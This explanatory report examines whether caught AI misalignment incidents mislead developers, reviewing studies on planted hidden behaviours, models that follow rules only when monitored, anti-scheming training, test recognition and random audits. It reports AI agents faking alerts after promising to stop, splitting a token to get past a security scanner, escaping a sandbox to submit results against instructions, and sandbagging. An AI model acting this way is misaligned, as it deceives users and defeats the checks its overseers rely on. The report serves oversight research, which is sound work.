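The agents behind the AI attacks of 2026 left traces that investigators could find. An agent that pursued an unintended aim without leaving traces would have gone unnoticed, and nobody knows whether such agents exist. But developers base much of what they believe about misalignment on the cases they caught, so it matters how far those cases could mislead them.

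The comparison with missing fraud labels is this report's analogy, not a result from AI research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a closely parallel case, a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks. If he covers them well, he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader and better at the job.

### How the record could improve while subtle cases remain

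The pessimistic argument is that checks catch crude misbehaviour more often than subtle misbehaviour, and researchers fit their theories and detectors to what the checks caught. Developers then train their models until the detectors find less misbehaviour, but the subtle kind may still be there.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 runs, crudely in 800 and subtly in 200. The checks catch 90% of the crude cases and 10% of the subtle ones, and the developer then trains the model against the caught cases.

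| | Before training | If training removes 95% of crude cases and 10% of subtle ones | If training removes 95% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude cases | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Subtle cases | 200 | 180 | 10 |
| Recorded cases | 740 | 54 | 37 |

Either way, recorded cases fall by more than 90%. A developer who sees 54 cases cannot know that the count would have been 37 if the subtle cases had disappeared too.

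Existing checks favour crude cases almost by definition, since a crude case is one that they can find. The caught cases therefore don't show whether there are many subtle ones or none. Developers also choose what to disclose, which filters the public record further. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents, OpenAI warns that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". *Scheming in the wild* (2026) instead gathers incidents from public reports. In one, an agent invented alerts about viral posts, with fake view counts, and continued after its user caught it and it promised to stop. Users can report an agent like this only if they realise that the numbers are false.

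There is good evidence that developers build detectors from caught cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, wrote new tests based on the model's failures, and added a monitor. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. A fraud team does much the same when it measures recall on labelled frauds, and both tests are weak in the same way because they include only cases that had already been caught.

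In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well tests built from past failures predict later ones. OpenAI keeps a set of user prompts that have led its models to produce forbidden content. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between one model and the next. OpenAI's set of prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of the 13, about as often as guessing would. A random sample of ordinary conversations, which the new model answered before its release, predicted it in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and an AI grader decided what counted as misbehaviour in both the forecasts and the outcomes. Still, the result suggests a collection of caught cases can be a poor guide to what a new model will do.

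Theories of misalignment depend less on caught cases. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) reasoned about scheming from how training works, years before the incidents of 2026. He estimated a chance of about 25% that a model somewhat more capable than a human, trained on varied, long tasks with the usual methods of the time, would perform well in training largely to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Crude incidents can't directly confirm or refute this personal estimate.

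The claim that subtle cases survive training is mostly conjecture. The strongest version is in a forum post, *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be*, which argues that developers will quickly remove any scheming they catch by halting deployment, training against it or showing the AI that schemes fail. Scheming would then persist only in models roughly capable enough to succeed at it. The author puts the chance that scheming ever arises naturally at 56%, but says the probabilities behind this rest on "vibes". The argument assumes that developers act on what they catch, but OpenAI saw several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and resumed its tests.

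### Why crude cases may be a good guide

If crude and subtle misbehaviour have the same cause, training that removes it should reduce both, as in the last column of the table. Fraud gives little reason to expect a shared cause, because the thief who clumsily uses a stolen card and the ring that builds up credit for six months are different people. But all copies of an AI model have the same training history and the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so what one copy does in a run that set off an alert is some evidence about what other copies do in runs that nobody examined.

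OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained its long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. Forgetting an instruction can also cause violations that nobody notices, so this training probably prevented some that OpenAI would have missed. OpenAI also says that improving the model's results on tests built from real failures made it safer in use, but it gives no figures for either effect.

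Some causes may also be common to several companies. For instance, any developer might reward a model for something slightly different from what the developer wanted. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that serious misalignment in one company's model is evidence about how hard alignment is for everyone. The paper recommends that developers explain why they don't expect a similar failure in their own models, and that they record worrying incidents before anyone has confirmed misalignment. Recording incidents early should reduce the number of cases left out because an investigator was unsure.

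Some caught cases involve skilful workarounds. When a security scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access token, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner, so the case shows how a model can defeat a check but isn't an example of a model hiding its aims from people.

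Crude cases also tend to come while mistakes still do little harm. In another run, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the task's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up. The main consequence was that other participants in a public speed contest copied its method. OpenAI could study the behaviour, pause the model and strengthen the safeguards before a similar escape did real damage.

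If models acquire the motive to scheme before the skill to hide it, there should be clumsy attempts first, and their absence would be reassuring. How reassuring depends on how likely it is that somebody would have noticed them. Suppose someone starts with a 25% belief that current models have the motive. If clumsy attempts had an 80% chance of coming to light by now and none has, the belief should fall to

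0.25 × 0.2 / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75) = 6%.

If the checks had only a 20% chance of catching scheming, the estimated probability of scheming should fall no further than 21%. Two people who agree about everything in the record can therefore still disagree about how likely scheming is, because they disagree about how good the checks are.

### Audits of models with a planted secret

To measure how well the checks work, researchers need misaligned models whose hidden failures they already know, because the truth about natural misalignment is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) proposed deliberately building models with particular failures. The term "model organism" comes from biology, and *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the approach to studying a disease in laboratory mice.

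Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a model to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Other teams, which didn't know the model's objective, then tried to find it by questioning the model, examining its internal workings or searching its training data. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

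A single failure is weak evidence about the value of access to the training data. The data were also useful partly because the first team had put the objective in them. If a model acquired an aim nobody intended, the data might contain no documents describing it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, by training models on either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its secret. An audit counted as successful if any of the ten was right, and the researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and set of tools.

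| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

More access did not always help. Tools for examining or changing the model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. The best tool, text continuation, worked in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, with either the milder or the tougher training against confession. On demonstration-trained models it brought only a modest gain, which largely disappeared with the tougher training.

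The chance of finding the same behaviour therefore depends heavily on how it got into the model. For natural misalignment, nobody knows this in advance, so nobody can say which of these success rates applies.

A detector aimed at familiar problems can miss others, as the results with Petri show. Its standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified the planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 with chat alone. A developer that used one tool for every audit would be misled about which problem was more common.

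Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so a wrong guess carried no penalty. An auditor of a newly trained model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and ten guesses about a harmless model would produce ten false alarms. The success rates are therefore like recall without precision. They also come from a small investigator model with a limited budget, so a more capable one might do better.

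### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

One reply to Hubinger and colleagues objected that their proposed experiments involved too much "spoonfeeding". If researchers give a model its motive, its situation and the chance to act, the result shows that the model can follow a plan, not that it would have formed one. Another reader considered the early, artificial experiments weak evidence about real systems but thought the later, more realistic ones were worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They proposed gradually reducing the help and recording how much a model still needed to fail. A failure that needed less help would be closer to one that arose by itself.

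Secrets that researchers plant in a model can be unnaturally easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves readable traces in its internal activity, and that findings about such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. Natural misalignment could therefore be harder or easier to detect than the planted kind.

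In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more natural case. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, traits that ordinary training might produce. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, followed rules only when they served a purpose, and understood how oversight works. None of the training material told it to behave differently when watched.

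The researchers then gave the model tasks in which company rules conflicted with helping users. In one sales task, the rule was to recommend the Pro plan over the Free plan, even though Free was always the better choice. A file in the system showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. The researchers trained the model only on monitored sessions, rewarding it for doing the task well and following the rule.

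Before the training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, across three tasks. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. When unmonitored, the model still tended to recommend the cheaper plan.

The reward could not prevent this because a model that always follows the rule and one that follows it only when watched act identically in monitored sessions, so they earn the same reward. More monitored sessions would not have revealed the difference. The two fraud departments likewise had the same labels but different amounts of undetected fraud.

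The experiment is the best evidence here that training can improve observed behaviour without changing unobserved behaviour. However, the researchers planted the traits and worded the requests partly to bring out the behaviour. After the same training, a model without those traits showed no such gap in two of the tasks and only some gap in the third. The result held fully on one other model and partly on another, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The scheming also didn't extend to an independent test of self-preservation. It is still unknown whether a commercial model has the necessary traits.

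### Training against scheming

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train scheming out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They taught the models to read and reason about a set of principles before acting. The first principle banned covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that other researchers had designed separately from the training.

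| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in conversations typical of real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The last row uses a different measurement method, so its fall is not directly comparable with the others. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand why deception fell less in the realistic conversations. One possible reason is that the model recognised the other evaluations as tests. OpenAI also says that visible scheming can fall either because the model has stopped scheming or because it has learned to hide it better.

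A later paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), found similar ambiguity in o3 by comparing an early version of the model with the released one. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, the share of runs with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about rewards or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped writing down what it was considering. The training also did not improve every visible result, since misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform.

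Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe how the record could become misleading without deliberate deception. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, then improve the model's score on them. If some models misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody is monitoring them, their failures will seldom become tests, so this process may keep favouring those models. The researchers present this as a possibility and did not measure it.

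### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Early in o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI was then training it to solve problems and had not yet started safety training. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem simply by not training against caught cases.

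The rise didn't make the model behave better. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant overall change. By contrast, covert actions became less common when OpenAI edited a model's reasoning to add the idea that this was a test, and more common when it removed that idea. Newer work is also divided. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study which found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

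*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound because written reasoning can leave out considerations that affect a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore also showed complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from a test.

| Source of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Mentioned an alignment test unprompted | Judged to be a test when asked |
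|---|---|---|
| Scheming tests | 26.8% | 99.99% |
| Real conversations | 0.018% | 5.38% |
| Real conversations with the last answer generated again | 0.007% | 5.12% |

In theory, o3's covert actions could have fallen from 13% to 0.4% entirely because it recognised that it was being tested. If it never acted covertly in tests it recognised and still did so in 13% of the others, it would have to recognise 97% of all the tests. GPT-5.2 could identify that many when asked, but nobody has shown that o3 did so without being asked, or that recognising tests changed its behaviour that much.

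Generating new answers within real conversations makes tests almost the same as ordinary use, but it works less well for dangerous situations that don't yet arise there. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model might reasonably suspect it is being tested whenever it gets a high-stakes task that nobody currently gives to AI. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

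### Few complaints, but unlimited reruns

AI misbehaviour is more like insurance fraud than card fraud as a source of labels, because a user who receives convincing false work has nothing like a card statement to check. Some victims do come forward. *Deviant Machines* includes a coercive blog post by an AI agent, known from the victim's account, although the agent's operator is unknown. But two of the organisations that Claude attacked had noticed nothing, and an agent that quietly does worse work than it could may have no identifiable victim.

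Developers have a great advantage over insurers because they can run the same model again from the same point. They can change a single fact, such as whether the session appears to be monitored, and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also repeat the same run many times to estimate how often the model misbehaves, which insurers can't do with a driver's claim.

Reruns work well for common misbehaviour but can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Ten runs from a given point have a 97% chance of showing misbehaviour at least once if it occurs in 30% of runs, but only about a 10% chance if it occurs in 1%. OpenAI also warns that its replays might not repeat the original misbehaviour, because models act partly at random and the company can't recreate the original environment exactly. Someone also has to choose which situations to rerun, and if they choose from a list of caught cases, the new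 labels will mostly concern crude misbehaviour too.

### Letting blocked actions continue in a simulation

Stripe approved a random share of suspicious payments to learn what its filter was blocking. An AI developer could likewise let through a random few of the agent actions that its monitor would normally stop. The developer could then estimate how many of the blocked actions were harmful, and would have new examples of the misbehaviour that the monitor usually prevents.

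The difficulty is that a mistake about a payment might cost $100, whereas a mistake about an agent could let it break into a hospital. The blocked actions would therefore have to continue in a simulation that looks real to the agent.

Williams and colleagues have built part of what this would need. They took about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by OpenAI employees and had a second AI model imitate the files, programs and websites that the agent used. The second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, results from past runs and read-only versions of network services. Another AI compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

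That result concerns ordinary programming work, and the researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge. To simulate a break-in, they would have to invent a believable victim that responds to whatever the agent tries. If the agent noticed the simulation, its actions would no longer show what it would have done in a real break-in. As with Stripe, letting blocked actions continue gives no information about subtle misbehaviour that the monitor never blocks.

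### Checking runs at random

Random audits can find misbehaviour that no monitor has flagged. Developers keep records of a great many conversations, and an AI grader can review far more cases than investigators could check by phone. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. One model had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They say that an automatic audit of the model's pre-release answers to a random sample of conversations would have revealed this habit. However, they already knew about the habit when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common.

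Finding rare failures takes much larger samples. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30 million. It could instead sample risky situations more heavily and weight the results to correct for this, but it would have to know which situations are risky.

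Williams and colleagues' sample excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They had good reasons for these exclusions, mostly to do with privacy. But those conversations had no chance of being sampled, so no weighting can recover what happened in them.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine targeted and random checks. Their method sends every decision with a low confidence score to an expert, along with a random share of the rest. When a random check finds an error, the method weights it as Stripe does and raises the confidence threshold. They prove that the share of errors that nobody checks will differ from the chosen target by no more than

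(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where η sets how far the threshold moves after an error, γ is the chance of a random check and n is the expected number of errors. The proof holds even if the AI changes its behaviour in response to past checks.

With η at 0.1 and γ at 5%, the limit on the result's distance from the target is 30/n, where n is the number of errors. With 3,000 errors, the result will be within one percentage point of the target. With 30, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. This matters for serious misalignment, where one would hope for few cases. The researchers discuss a different measure for rare errors.

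The proof also assumes that the expert recognises every error, which is no safer to assume here than in insurance. A developer could estimate how often auditors miss misbehaviour by secretly adding runs of models with planted misbehaviour to the sample. If auditors found 60% of the planted cases, the developer could divide the number of natural cases they found by 0.6. The corrected figure would be right only if natural misbehaviour were as easy to spot as the planted kind.

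Training also needs unpredictable checks. The Kimi model could tell from a file which sessions would be scored. If the researchers had also scored a random share of the sessions that looked unmonitored, following the rule only when watched would have lowered its reward. This works only if the model believes nobody is watching those sessions, which becomes harder to arrange as models get better at recognising tests.

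### Searching without a list of known failures

The German insurer's isolation forests looked for unusual claims without learning from past fraud labels. AI developers can do something similar by asking an auditing model to look for anything the developer wouldn't want, rather than for behaviours on a list. The audit that could have found the calculator habit worked this way. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of what such a search can detect, since it concerns only one habit.

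An auditing model can also create new situations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from real, harmless programming sessions and has an auditor continue them for several more turns. Because the beginning is real, the agent has fewer clues that it is in a test. The auditor can lead the agent into situations that wouldn't come up in a single reply. But somebody still decides where the auditor should steer, and may base that choice on failures people already know about.

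A search for unusual behaviour fails if a scheming model behaves like an honest one wherever the developer looks. But a developer can also examine the model's internals, whereas an insurer has only what the driver chose to say. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models with public weights all had some internal distinction between tests and real use. In principle, a developer could search for runs in which a model's internal activity does not match its statements.

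For such a search, the developer would need to know what an honest model's internal activity looks like and have people who can judge the runs that stand out. In *AuditBench*, the tools for inspecting internal activity helped mainly on models that were already easier to audit, and the researchers could check each guess against a secret they had planted. If the behavior had arisen naturally, an investigator who found something odd would still have to work out whether it was misalignment.
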